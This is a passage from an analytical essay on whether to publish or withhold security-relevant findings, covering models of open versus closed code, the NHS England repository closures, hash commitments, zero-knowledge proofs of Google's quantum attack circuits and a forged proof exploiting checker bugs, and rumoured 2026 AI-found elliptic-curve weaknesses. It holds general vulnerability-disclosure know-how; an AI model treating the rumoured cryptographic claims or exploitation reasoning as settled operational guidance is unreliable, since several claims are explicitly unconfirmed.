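A software exploit loses value as people install patches, so its permanence is a limited problem, although the PHP case suggests that many systems stay unpatched for years. A weapon design, however, may have no equivalent of a patch. In that case, a monitored service is safer as long as its safeguards work and nobody else offers the same capability without them. Madhavapeddy's switch to a Chinese model suggests that the second condition may not last long.

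Hosting a powerful model makes less sense when the task is sorting invoices or assigning jobs to machines. A published program for such a task will never do anything else, and there is little reason to recall it. Releasing a model's weights combines the disadvantages of hosting a model and publishing a program, because people can produce new artifacts indefinitely and nobody can switch the model off.

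## When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Publishing a readable version of a program can sometimes lower the risk, because sealing the program also keeps it from people who could fix what it attacks, such as the maker of the lock. Security researchers have worked out when to expect this, mostly through debates about ciphers and open-source software.

### Secret keys and public designs

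In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs advised designers of military ciphers to assume that the enemy knows how their system works. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even when an opponent knows everything about it except the key. A key is short and its owner can replace it in minutes, but every machine of the same type shares one design, so a single captured machine or talkative engineer exposes everyone who uses that design.

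The UK government has explained the idea with padlocks, according to UKAuthority's *New documents convey message that open code can be as secure*. Everyone knows how a padlock works, but they still need the key to open one. The master-keyed locks that Blaze studied were not secure in this way, because anyone who understood the design could turn an ordinary key into a master key.

The principle is about what designers should assume, not whether they should publish. Publishing the design of a system that secretly relies on obscurity will hurt its users. The principle also applies only to systems that somebody is defending. A legible attack program or weapon design has no key to keep secret, so the case for publishing it must rest on what defenders can do after reading it.

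### Anderson's cancelling factor

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, argues in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that, under standard assumptions, access to source code helps attackers as much as it helps the people who test software.

The model treats an attack as one more test of the program. Each flaw has its own small chance of turning up in a test, and testers fix every flaw they find. The easy flaws go first, so progress slows down. After *t* tests, the chance that the next one reveals a security flaw is about

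*E* ≈ *K*/*t*,

where *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with. Twice as much testing halves the chance of a successful attack.

Now suppose that flaws are λ times harder to find without the source code. If the testers had the source and the attackers don't, the attackers' chance of success falls to *K*/(λ*t*). But if the testers also had to work without it, their *t* tests achieved only as much as *t*/λ tests with the source. More flaws are left, and the attackers are slower at finding them:

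*E* ≈ (1/λ) × *K*/(*t*/λ) = *K*/*t*.

Closing the source slows the search for flaws by a factor of λ for both testers and attackers. The two effects cancel, so the closed program is exactly as safe as an open one. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. At λ = 5, a flaw that takes ten minutes to find with the source takes 50 minutes without it.

Commercial software falls between the two cases. A company's own testers have the source code, but Anderson expects far more testing in total from the tens of thousands of customers who try an early version without it. The formulas also give a break-even point for closing a program's source. Closing it slows attackers by a factor of λ but loses the testing that outsiders would have done with the source. The closed program is safer only if it still gets more than 1/λ of the testing that the open one would have had,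 or a quarter if λ = 4. AI systems that are good at reading compiled files push λ down towards 1, and a closed program then needs almost as much testing as an open one to be as safe.

*K* may differ as well, because programmers who expect strangers to read their code may write it more carefully.

### When defenders must find every flaw

The cancellation depends on four assumptions: that there are enough flaws for averages to be meaningful, that the flaws are independent, that people find them at random, and that developers fix them immediately. These assumptions often don't hold for real software, and Anderson offers the result mainly as a guide to which factors matter in a particular case.

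Anderson's most worrying example is a system with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker needs only one, and will find one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, and the chance that these include the one the attacker found is about 0.1%. Anderson compares the defenders to a sheriff's men in the Wild West, who have to guard every bank while the bandits choose which one to rob.

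Publishing source code helps attackers more than defenders in this case. It speeds up both sides, but the extra flaws defenders find barely reduce the total, so attacks become about λ times as frequent, with almost nothing to offset the increase. The imbalance should be much smaller for a program of a few hundred lines, where reviewers might find every flaw, or where a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws. This favours short AI-written programs over large ones.

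Anderson also reports the security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that if flaws are so numerous that two people rarely find the same one, fixing a flaw hardly makes the patched software safer, but the published fix makes unpatched copies easy to attack. That premise did not hold for the PHP flaws, which several teams found independently.

Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch (2010), in *The Mathematics of Obscurity*, model the contest as a race. Each day, every attacker has a chance *p* of finding a particular flaw and every defender has a chance *q*. The chance that at least one of *a* attackers finds it that day is *P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵃ, and for *d* defenders it is *Q* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵈ. The defenders win if they find the flaw on an earlier day than the attackers, which happens with probability

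*W* = *Q*(1 − *P*) / (*Q*(1 − *P*) + *P*).

Adding defenders pushes *Q* towards 1, but *W* never rises above 1 − *P*. With 15 flaws, the defenders have to win 15 races, so their best possible chance is (1 − *P*)¹⁵. For 500 attackers who each have a 0.005% chance per day of finding a flaw, that is 69%, however many defenders join. If hiding the source made each attacker a tenth as likely to find one, it would be 96%. Härtig and colleagues conclude that obscurity is the only effective deterrent in such a case.

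The ceiling results largely from two of the model's assumptions, that both sides start searching on the same day and that attackers win if both sides find a flaw on the same day. 1 − *P* is therefore the chance that no attacker succeeds on day one. A developer can start earlier by searching the code before publishing it, and AI systems have made a thorough search much cheaper. The model also leaves out well-meaning outsiders who test closed programs, and the time it takes to install a fix.

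### What each side gains from disclosure

Anderson's model is about source code. In 2004, the legal scholar Peter Swire asked more broadly why computer scientists say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say loose lips sink ships. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises his answer, which sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and defenders.

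| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrets | Information sharing |

Swire attributes much of the difference to how often an attacker can try. Secrecy works best against a first attack. An army keeps the map of its minefield secret because outsiders have little to teach it, and an enemy without the map would lose soldiers learning the layout. Someone attacking a firewall, a cipher or a mass-market program can try again and again with almost no effort or risk and learn from every failure, so hiding the design protects it only for a while.

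The open-source view assumes that disclosure gives attackers little, improves the design of defences, and spreads those defences to others. Swire argues that at least one of these assumptions often fails. Disclosure does the most good when a system has many users whom nobody can warn privately or order to act. PHP was such a system, since its developers could warn distributors in confidence but not the owners of millions of websites.

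Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) break these effects down further in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They wrote after OpenAI had delayed releasing its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and critics had objected with arguments from computer security. Two master's students rebuilt the model, partly to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that the critics' arguments work for software flaws because of particular facts about software, which may not hold elsewhere.

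Attackers can often find a software flaw for themselves, and publishing it does less harm if they would soon have known about it anyway. But Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that some other researcher would have published the same thing. If every researcher in a field reasons that way, everything gets published, so they suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to follow.

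Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it alone. Who is in the zone depends on what is released. An insight helps skilled readers who had narrowly missed it, while finished code helps less skilled readers, since skilled ones could have written it from the description. AI assistance probably shifts the zone towards less skilled people. Those who once needed the published method can now get it from a model, which can also help people apply a method they previously could not have used.

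How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew about the problem, whether a good solution exists, and how hard that solution is to distribute. A website's owner can fix a flaw for all visitors in one step, but master-keyed locks had to be replaced by hand, building by building. Defenders can also waste the time they have. Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, recalls giving one company nine months' notice of a flaw, and its departments spent that time arguing about whose fault it was.

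The framework covers only security. A result that helps attackers somewhat more than defenders may still be worth publishing for its benefits to medicine or the economy.

### A patchable flaw, a broken cipher and a pathogen

Suppose an AI system produces three legible artifacts: a report on a software flaw that has a quick fix, a method for breaking a widely used cipher, and a biological design for which no treatment or vaccine exists.

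| | Software flaw | Broken cipher | Biological design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often | Few of them, unless they have similar AI | Few of them, unless they have similar AI |
| Can they use it? | Often at once | Yes, on messages they can intercept | Only with materials and laboratory skill |
| Can defenders act on it? | Yes, by patching | Yes, by changing the cipher | Hardly |
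| How fast does the defence spread? | Days or weeks, where owners patch | Years | There is nothing to spread |

Publication does the most good for the software flaw, because the patch removes the problem completely and often installs automatically, and attackers could probably have found the flaw anyway. Coordinated disclosure therefore suits this case. Withholding the details after the patch is released has little benefit now that AI systems can turn a patch into an exploit within hours.

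The cipher is harder to judge. Users need a warning, since they will not pay to replace a cipher they believe is sound. But replacing it means changing every device at both ends of every connection, and an opponent who has stored old messages can still read them afterwards. A system that has been kept obscure for years can also fail quickly once outsiders examine it. Anderson gives the example of the processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs. Few outsiders had examined these processors in about 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

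The exposure formula for patches, *E*(*T*) = 100,000 × *τ* × e^(−*T*/*τ*), applies here if users begin to replace the flawed system straight away and attackers get a working method only after *T*. Exposure falls by half when *T* = *τ* ln 2, which is about ten days for software with *τ* = 14 days and about 25 months for the cipher if its *τ* is three years. Keeping a method secret for 25 months would be difficult even if no other AI system could rediscover it. Publishing the warning straight away and the method much later seems the best policy, though the warning shows skilled readers where to look.

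For the biological design, *τ* is in effect infinite. A delay postpones the danger but does not reduce the number of people exposed, unless somebody uses the time to develop a countermeasure. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, which blocks the main way publication could help defenders. They make a similar point about nuclear research, where a blueprint for a centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. The need for laboratory skill keeps many readers out of the Goldilocks zone, which limits the harm but does not help defenders. The case for publishing such a design is therefore very weak, although showing it to a few people who could work on a treatment might be worthwhile.

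### Evidence from recorded attacks

Few studies have tested whether openness helps attackers in practice. *Is open source security a myth* compares published flaws and patches in 17 open and closed packages, and notes that many earlier studies looked at only one or a few packages.

The best-known test is by Sam Ransbotham of Boston College. According to HITBSecNews' *Open-Source Could Mean an Open Door for Hackers* (2010), he matched 400 million alerts, collected over two years from intrusion detection systems, with the characteristics of the software and flaws involved. These systems watch networks for signs of attack. His findings, quoted in LinuxInsider's *FOSS*, were that flaws in open-source software were more likely to be attacked than those in closed software, and that the attacks spread sooner and further, with more attempts.

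This is consistent with Anderson's equation, which describes the long run. An attacker who hears of a new type of attack can quickly check whether it works on open code, and Anderson expected such short-term effects to matter. Ransbotham's result is also about how dangerous each flaw is once people know about it. If outside reviewers remove enough flaws before anyone attacks them, an open program can be safer overall even though each remaining flaw is more dangerous.

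In *Open Source Not Exploited More Often*, the security researcher Dave Aitel, posting as dave (2010), objected that Ransbotham's conclusions needed much more analysis and that a better analysis would probably contradict them. The alerts are an imperfect measure because they record attempted attacks, and mostly those that a detection system has been configured to recognise. If public code makes it easier to configure detection, open-source flaws will produce more alerts even when attackers treat open-source and closed-source flaws alike.

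The security firm RiskSense later found published exploit code for 89 of 2,694 flaws in 54 major open-source projects, or 3.3%, according to Dark Reading's *Flaws Found in Some Open Source Projects Exploited More Often*. The share varied between projects, reaching at least one in ten in the most-targeted ones. RiskSense did not compare these projects with closed ones, and its count predates AI systems that can write exploits on request, so the figures are a poor guide to the current risk.

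### The NHS closes its code

In spring 2026 NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, decided that because of AI, the risks of publishing its code now outweighed the benefits. It had published its code for years, in line with UK government policy. *Open by Default After AI* (2026), a guest post for the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, says that NHS England changed its approach after receiving reports of vulnerabilities through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which used Claude Mythos Preview.

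SDLC-8, a guidance note dated 29 April, told staff to make all code repositories private by default. A repository could stay public only if its team showed an exceptional need and a board of engineers approved. The note argued that public repositories reveal design decisions and configuration details as well as code, and that AI models can now take in and reason about all of this on a large scale. It presented the rule as a precaution while NHS England assessed the change.

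Terence Eden, a former civil servant who had helped write the government's open-source guidance, made the leaked plan public. In *NHS goes to war against open source*, Eden (2026) objects that most of the repositories hold material such as data sets, guidance and website designs, which could not realistically cause a security incident. He recalls that the NHS published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app as soon as the app came out, and that this caused no security incidents despite millions of installations. He also helped back up every NHS repository, since the licences allow anyone to republish them. He had argued in an earlier post, *Does Mythos mean you need to shut down your Open Source repositories?*, that most weaknesses lie in the operating systems and libraries an organisation gets from others, so closing its own code does not remove them.

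The Free Software Foundation Europe, a charity that campaigns for open code, argues in *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) that hiding the code stops independent experts from inspecting it and reporting problems, while attackers can still study the running systems.

On 14 May the government's own digital service took a similar position. Its guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, accepts that source code helps attackers and that AI may increase the advantage, but describes this as "usually incremental" compared with whether a system has weaknesses and how fast its owners fix them. It recommends that departments keep code open by default. To close any, they should write a short threat model that identifies the attacker, what publication would add, and a realistic path to harm. They should also review the exception periodically.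 OpenSSF notes that NHS England had published no threat model.

The point about old copies is strong for code that was already public, but it weakens with time. A copy from May 2026 doesn't contain anything the NHS wrote afterwards, and it becomes less accurate with each change to the running system. The point doesn't apply to a developer deciding whether to release an AI-written program for the first time.

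Eden exaggerates when he says that AI tools are just as effective against closed systems. Claude Mythos Preview worked from compiled files when it found flaws in closed software, but much of the code behind a website never leaves its owner's servers. AI agents did poorly at rebuilding programs from behaviour alone, so λ is probably still well above 1 for such code.

Anderson's break-even rule therefore implies that closing new code could make sense for an organisation that searches the code thoroughly itself. The best argument for NHS England's decision is that it had access to reports from one of the strongest models of the time. But it may not have had enough staff to follow up on them. A commenter on Eden's post pointed to a *Digital Health News* report from December 2025, before Mythos, in which a source said that NHS England was withdrawing its open-source policies partly because it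 doubted it could maintain the software. If an organisation in that position closes its code, it loses outside testers it cannot replace.

Both sides got new evidence in November 2026. Chris Nesbitt-Smith of the security company ControlPlane used Claude models to examine 349 public codebases from 33 UK public bodies, and found problems in two-thirds of them. *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026) reports more than 100 serious flaws. The worst example, described in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026), was a working login credential that the Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals, had left in published code for 18 months. It gave access to all the document sites in the organisation's Microsoft system.

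An attacker with the same models could have found all this, which supports NHS England's fear. But an outside reviewer found it, and he could do so because the code was public. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the Inspectorate had published a key along with the design, and the government guidance forbids storing keys in any repository, public or private. Still, the credential stayed in the public code for 18 months, which is awkward for supporters of openness. Anderson had warned that a program is protected only by the scrutiny it actually gets, and nobody seems to have looked at this code closely enough in that time to get the credential removed.

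NHS England has not changed its mind. Estimates of how many repositories it had closed by mid-May ranged from nearly 200 to more than 850. Näder (2026) reports in *Public code does not stay public by itself* that at least 152 more disappeared from four NHS-related organisations between the start of September and 23 November, and that about a third of those organisations' repositories had gone since May. The missing repositories include code for vaccination and screening services and for producing health statistics. The government guidance had warned that closure can become a "one-way door", because teams that work in private drift apart and it takes more and more work to make their code fit to publish.

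## Announcing a result without the method

Someone who warns that a cipher is broken but withholds the method is asking people to spend years replacing equipment because of an attack they haven't seen. Some will suspect a mistake, and others will suspect a trick, since anyone who has bet against a cryptocurrency profits when its owners panic. Whoever issues the warning wants to be believed while revealing as little as possible. Cryptographers have two tools for this, the hash commitment and the zero-knowledge proof, and researchers used both in 2026 to announce methods of attack. Neither tool limits what a skilled reader can infer from the announcement itself.

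### Sealing a report with a hash

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always produces the same code, but changing even one comma produces an entirely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its code or to make two files that share a code. A researcher can therefore publish the code now and the file later. Anyone can then run the file through the same function. If the result matches the published code, the file existed in exactly this wording when the code was published.

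Anthropic published such hashes in April 2026 because readers could not check its claims about the flaws Claude Mythos Preview had found, almost all of which were still unpatched. One 56-character hash stands for a report on a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps customers' programs apart when they share a computer in a data centre. Carlini and colleagues do not name the program, but they disclose that it is written in a programming language meant to prevent memory errors, that the flaw lets one customer's software write outside its own memory, and that the model failed to turn the flaw into a working exploit. Few programs fit that description, so the text reveals more about the flaw than the hash does.

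A hash also fails to hide anything that an outsider can guess. Suppose a researcher publishes the hash of a single line that names a program and one of its files, and there are ten million plausible combinations. A computer that tries a million a second will find the right one within ten seconds. The researcher can prevent this by adding a long random string to the document before hashing it, and publishing the string later with the document. If the string has 128 random bits, the outsider has to try up to 2¹²⁸ strings (about 3 × 10³⁸) for each guess. A report of several pages is harder to guess because every word has to match, but a random string is easy to add and works however predictable the text is.

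A matching hash does not show that the report is correct, that its author discovered the flaw, or that nobody else knows about it. A dishonest forecaster could publish hashes of both "the price will rise" and "the price will fall" and later reveal only the correct prediction. Anthropic's promise to reveal the text behind every hash in its post offers some protection, because readers can count the hashes that remain unexplained. But the limit of 90 plus 45 days starts when Anthropic reports a flaw to the affected party, not when it publishes the hash, so a reader who finds a hash still unexplained months later can't tell whether the deadline has passed.

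Readers can use the hashes to check whether Anthropic had what it claimed only after it publishes the material behind them. Defenders who have to decide today whether to believe the claim must rely on other evidence. Contractors whom Anthropic hired had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

### Proving that a secret works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces people now. It is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true, and it reveals nothing else about why.

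Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball, and her colour-blind friend Ben believes they are identical. Ben holds one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, and either swaps the balls or doesn't. He then shows them again, and Ann tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. So after 20 correct answers Ben can be confident that the balls differ, although he still doesn't know which one is red.

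Modern versions replace the conversation with a file that anyone can check, and they can prove that an ordinary computer program ran correctly. In *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, the security company Trail of Bits gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. Someone runs it on 2 and 3, then publishes the output, 5, with a proof. Readers can confirm that the program ran correctly and produced 5, but they can't tell whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. If the program instead tests a secret design, the owner can prove that the design passes without revealing it.

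### Google's hidden circuits

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects much of the web's traffic as well as the signatures that authorise bitcoin payments. Each user picks a secret number *k* and publishes the point

*Q* = *kP*,

where *P* is a fixed public point on a curve and *kP* means *P* added to itself *k* times, under a special rule for adding points. Computing *Q* from *k* is quick. Recovering *k* from *Q* is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, and for a 256-bit key cryptographers believed that this takes an ordinary computer about 2¹²⁸ steps. A large quantum computer could do it far faster with Shor's algorithm, but nobody has yet built one that is large enough.

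In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (March 2026), Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues lowered the estimate of how large a quantum computer must be to break elliptic curve cryptography. One version of the attack needs at most 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates (the operations that largely determine the running time). Another needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Under Google's hardware assumptions, either version would run in minutes on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate.

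Google kept secret its circuits, the exact lists of quantum operations that make up the method. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) write that they wanted to avoid giving bad actors a roadmap. They also worried about publishing a number without evidence, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, and an unsupported claim that someone can break it is itself a kind of attack. The zero-knowledge proof addressed both concerns. Babbush and Neven had also consulted the US government, and they urged other research teams to do the same.

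Craig Gidney, a co-author of the Google paper, had found the main improvement a year earlier and planned to publish it as he had published earlier ones. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls that this time he met objections. He thinks it is possible, though unlikely, that a quantum computer able to break these keys will exist within years, before some companies have replaced their cryptography. The proof was a compromise that gave defenders the figures they needed for planning.

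The proof covered less than the headline figures. It applied to a secret circuit that performed a single addition of two points, which Shor's algorithm repeats many times. The program behind the proof ran this circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked every answer and counted the operations. For the version with fewer qubits, the proof gave limits of 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates per addition. The whole attack takes about 33 times as many gates. Readers had to rely on the paper's ordinary reasoning for the step from one addition to the whole attack, and for the estimates of hardware and running time.

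Random tests also leave some room for error. A circuit that gives wrong answers on a share ε of all inputs passes every test with probability

(1 − ε)⁹⁰²⁴.

If ε is 1%, this probability is less than one in 10³⁹. If ε is 0.1%, it is about one in 8,000, and if ε is 0.01%, it is 41%. So the proof rules out a circuit that often fails but not one that fails once in 10,000 times. Rare failures matter little here because, as Trail of Bits notes, Shor's algorithm tolerates them. They would matter to a developer who wanted to prove, without revealing the code, that a medical program never recommends homeopathy. To prove that, the secret input would have to be a formal proof that covers every case.

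### A forged proof

Two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published a proof of a circuit that seemed better than Google's on every measure. According to the proof, the circuit used 8.3 million operations instead of 17 million, 1,164 qubits instead of 1,175, and no Toffoli gates. Google's software accepted the proof, although the circuit could not run on any quantum computer.

The forgers used two mistakes in the testing program. One let an operation run without being counted, which hid nearly six million Toffoli gates. The other let the circuit erase information, which the operations of a quantum circuit cannot do. The first mistake let the forgers report any number of Toffoli gates. If they had chosen a believable figure instead of zero, nobody could have told the result from a genuine discovery by looking at the proof.

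Google fixed the program and revised its paper in April without changing the scientific claims. The cryptography had worked as intended, showing that the program had run and printed those numbers, but the program was wrong. The faulty key derivation in *The Prover Is the Judge* passed its proofs for a similar reason. Trail of Bits concludes that a zero-knowledge proof still requires trust, but in programming languages, compilers and proof systems rather than in scientific experts.

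Trail of Bits could find the mistakes only because Google had published the simulator with thorough instructions. Developers who want to hide an artifact should therefore make the program that tests it as easy to read as possible.

### Gidney's case for publishing openly

The proof revealed nothing about the circuits, but Google's earlier papers contained clues. According to Gidney, the most resource-intensive step in adding two points is a multiplication, which is also a major part of the work in an unrelated quantum algorithm. Four months before the announcement, his group published a paper on that algorithm explaining how to multiply using less memory. The group knew that anyone who read its papers could apply this technique to adding points. André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the Inria centre in Rennes, did so within about two months. His circuits need similar resources, with slightly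 fewer Toffoli gates, and use the same key ideas.

Readers could also find a clue in the published figures. Trail of Bits pointed out that earlier circuits of a common type used 512 extra qubits to keep one step reversible, and that Google's total was too low to include them. Anyone starting from that type of circuit therefore knew they had to eliminate those extra qubits.

Gidney now thinks researchers should simply publish such results, and gives three reasons. First, an announcement draws attention, and quantum computing is such a small field that the number of people working on a problem could easily grow a hundredfold. Because of Google's paper, someone is already setting up a public contest to improve the point addition. Second, knowing that a solution exists can be enough to find it. Gidney cites George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were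 homework. Third, a proof reveals who has the secret and could be threatened for it.

The first two reasons show that an announcement gives away more than silence, but not that it gives away more than open publication, which also draws attention and reveals that a solution exists. To favour publication, Gidney also has to claim that such secrets last too briefly to be worth keeping. This seems right for Google's circuits. No machine can run them yet, so the delay until June didn't hinder attackers, while researchers lost two months in which they could have checked and improved the work.

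A two-month delay would help much more if attackers could use the method at once and defenders could respond quickly. In the earlier example of 100,000 systems whose owners patch with a time constant of *τ* = 14 days, a delay of 60 days removes almost 99% of the exposure. For a cipher that takes years to replace, with *τ* at three years, the same delay removes about 5%.

Knowing that a solution exists doesn't always help much. The AI agents tested on ProgramBench knew a solution existed because they could run each program, but they failed to rebuild any of the programs completely. Dantzig, by contrast, had the right training, and his problems were within reach of known techniques. In the Google case, the key technique had already been published.

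The third reason applies to anyone who announces a secret under their own name, whether through a proof, a hash or a press release. It is weak for circuits that nobody can run, and Gidney raises it mainly for a world in which quantum computers already exist. Publishing removes the motive to threaten or rob the authors, as does complete silence unless someone leaks the secret.

Trail of Bits also objects that defenders eventually need the technical details, which security researchers usually publish about 30 days after a patch. A proof can show people that they should hurry, but it doesn't replace that later disclosure.

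### What it costs to fill the gap

Schrottenloher took two months to reconstruct a method that a publication had left out. His time can't serve as a general estimate of how long such work takes, because the key idea was already in print when he started and he was the first to succeed among an unknown number of people who tried.

A rough formula shows what the cost depends on. Suppose one serious attempt to find a method costs *c*, the chance that any such method exists is *p*, and an attempt finds it with probability *q* if it does exist. Averaged over many problems of this kind, each success costs

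*c* / (*p* × *q*).

The figures below are invented, but they show how quickly the cost can fall.

| What the reader knows | *p* | *q* | *c* | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 10% | $1 million | $500 million |
| A method exists | 100% | 10% | $1 million | $10 million |
| A method exists, and roughly where to look | 100% | 50% | $1 million | $2 million |
| The same, with AI agents doing the work | 100% | 50% | $10,000 | $20,000 |

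In this example, the largest saving comes from learning that a method exists, because most of the cost had come from searching for methods that did not exist. Bostrom's idea hazard works this way. Any credible announcement gives others that saving, however strong the cryptography behind it. A size estimate or an earlier paper by the same authors raises *q*. The announcer cannot control *c*, which falls for every problem at once as AI agents improve. Agents can also read everything a research group has ever published, so they can find a clue in an old paper more easily than Schrottenloher could. In an early example, Madhavapeddy's agents found a software flaw after a slight hint.

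### The findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers testing unreleased models had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and pose no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the US standards institute NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics.

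The two companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027; they had planned to take several years.

The statement followed a week of confusion, described in *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). In late November there were rumours that AI was close to settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of systems that hold classified information to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency said in a press release that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some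 cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai, 2026).

On the same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", and eight technology companies endorsed the call to upgrade. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal". He said people should assume it concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main kinds of public-key cryptography. According to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026), he later walked this back and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in security companies rose. By Saturday, a US official was assuring Caputo and colleagues that people did not need to hoard food.

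Anthropic and OpenAI published neither a hash nor a zero-knowledge proof with their statement, so outsiders had to rely on testimony. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid. Two rival companies and two governments are unlikely to have invented the same story, but they are not four independent checks, because the British agency got its information from an NSA briefing. Their testimony also doesn't show outsiders how serious the weaknesses are.

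Anthropic handled another finding from the same weeks differently, publishing the mathematics in full. Its models had found a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which underlies several post-quantum standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group then assessed the attack. The group's 21 cryptographers, including Dan Boneh, a co-author of Google's paper, serve in a personal capacity and advise on how to disclose a break. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that breaking the current standards this way takes vastly more computation than the best attacks already known.

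The reviewers reached that conclusion within two weeks of receiving the papers, partly by using AI models to improve the attack and estimate its cost, which they could do only because they had the method. Their assessment does not cover the withheld findings. The group's role was also unclear at first. An Anthropic employee announced the group on social media, then explained that it was independent of the company. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) noted that the group's website did not specify how it chooses incidents or whether it has any formal authority.

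### What outsiders worked out

In less than a day, a skilled reader made a good guess at what the NSA had left out. In the advisory that accompanied its press release, the NSA told organisations to look for certain algorithms in their systems, including all elliptic curves except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. The list did not include RSA. From this, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also concluded that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the discoveries came from AI companies and the NSA mentioned no advance in quantum hardware.

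The inference was uncertain. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi objected that the NSA had dropped P-256, the most common 256-bit curve, from its approved list a decade earlier, so its absence was weak evidence of a new attack. But more clues followed, and int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) collects them. They include a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense, meaning weaker than it should be. Google's Chrome team also announced that from 15 March 2027 its browser would stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to the authorities that vouch for websites.

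Chrome's decision illustrates that people can't replace a weak algorithm until someone tells them which one it is. Any useful instruction to defenders therefore also tells attackers which algorithm to target, however it is worded. Researchers can still withhold the method, but they can't keep the target secret for long.

*Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) reports that within about two weeks, people went from claiming that "encryption is broken" to making a specific claim about elliptic curves. Cryptographers had believed that a key had half as many bits of security as its length, and the rumoured algorithm would reduce that to a third of its length. Nobody has confirmed this. If it is true, a 256-bit key offers about 85 bits of security instead of 128, and an attack takes roughly seven trillion times fewer steps. Cook estimates that breaking one key would still cost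 around $100 million in energy, give or take a factor of ten. A 384-bit key would offer the 128 bits of security expected from a 256-bit key, which fits the NSA's advice.

A rumour this specific could help a researcher more than the official statements did, because it gives them a target and lets them discard approaches that can't reach it. But it could also be wrong. Earlier rumours concerned RSA, and anyone who acted on them may have wasted their time.

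If the rumour is right, the companies could have offered better evidence without revealing their method. Outsiders could generate a 160-bit key, which takes about 2⁸⁰ steps to break by the old methods but only about 2⁵³ by the new one, and ask the companies to find the secret number. A correct answer would convince experts, and anyone could check it quickly. It would also confirm that the method targets elliptic curves and show roughly how much it weakens them, which neither company has been willing to disclose.

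The most useful clue for a rival laboratory may be the word "separately" in the joint statement. If two companies found the weaknesses independently, others with comparable models probably can too. Withholding exact dates makes sense because they would help a rival work out how capable a model has to be to find the weaknesses. If someone reconstructed the method as quickly as Schrottenloher did, the method would be public in early February 2027, before Chrome's deadline and before Anthropic and OpenAI have finished upgrading. Reconstruction may take longer if no earlier paper contains the key idea.

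### Too much secrecy or too much research

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) argues that the authorities disclosed too little. NIST, which is responsible for civilian standards, issued one short statement that named no algorithms. He understands that the experts who know the details have sworn to keep them secret. The most useful technical information therefore came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, and everyone else had to work from small clues.

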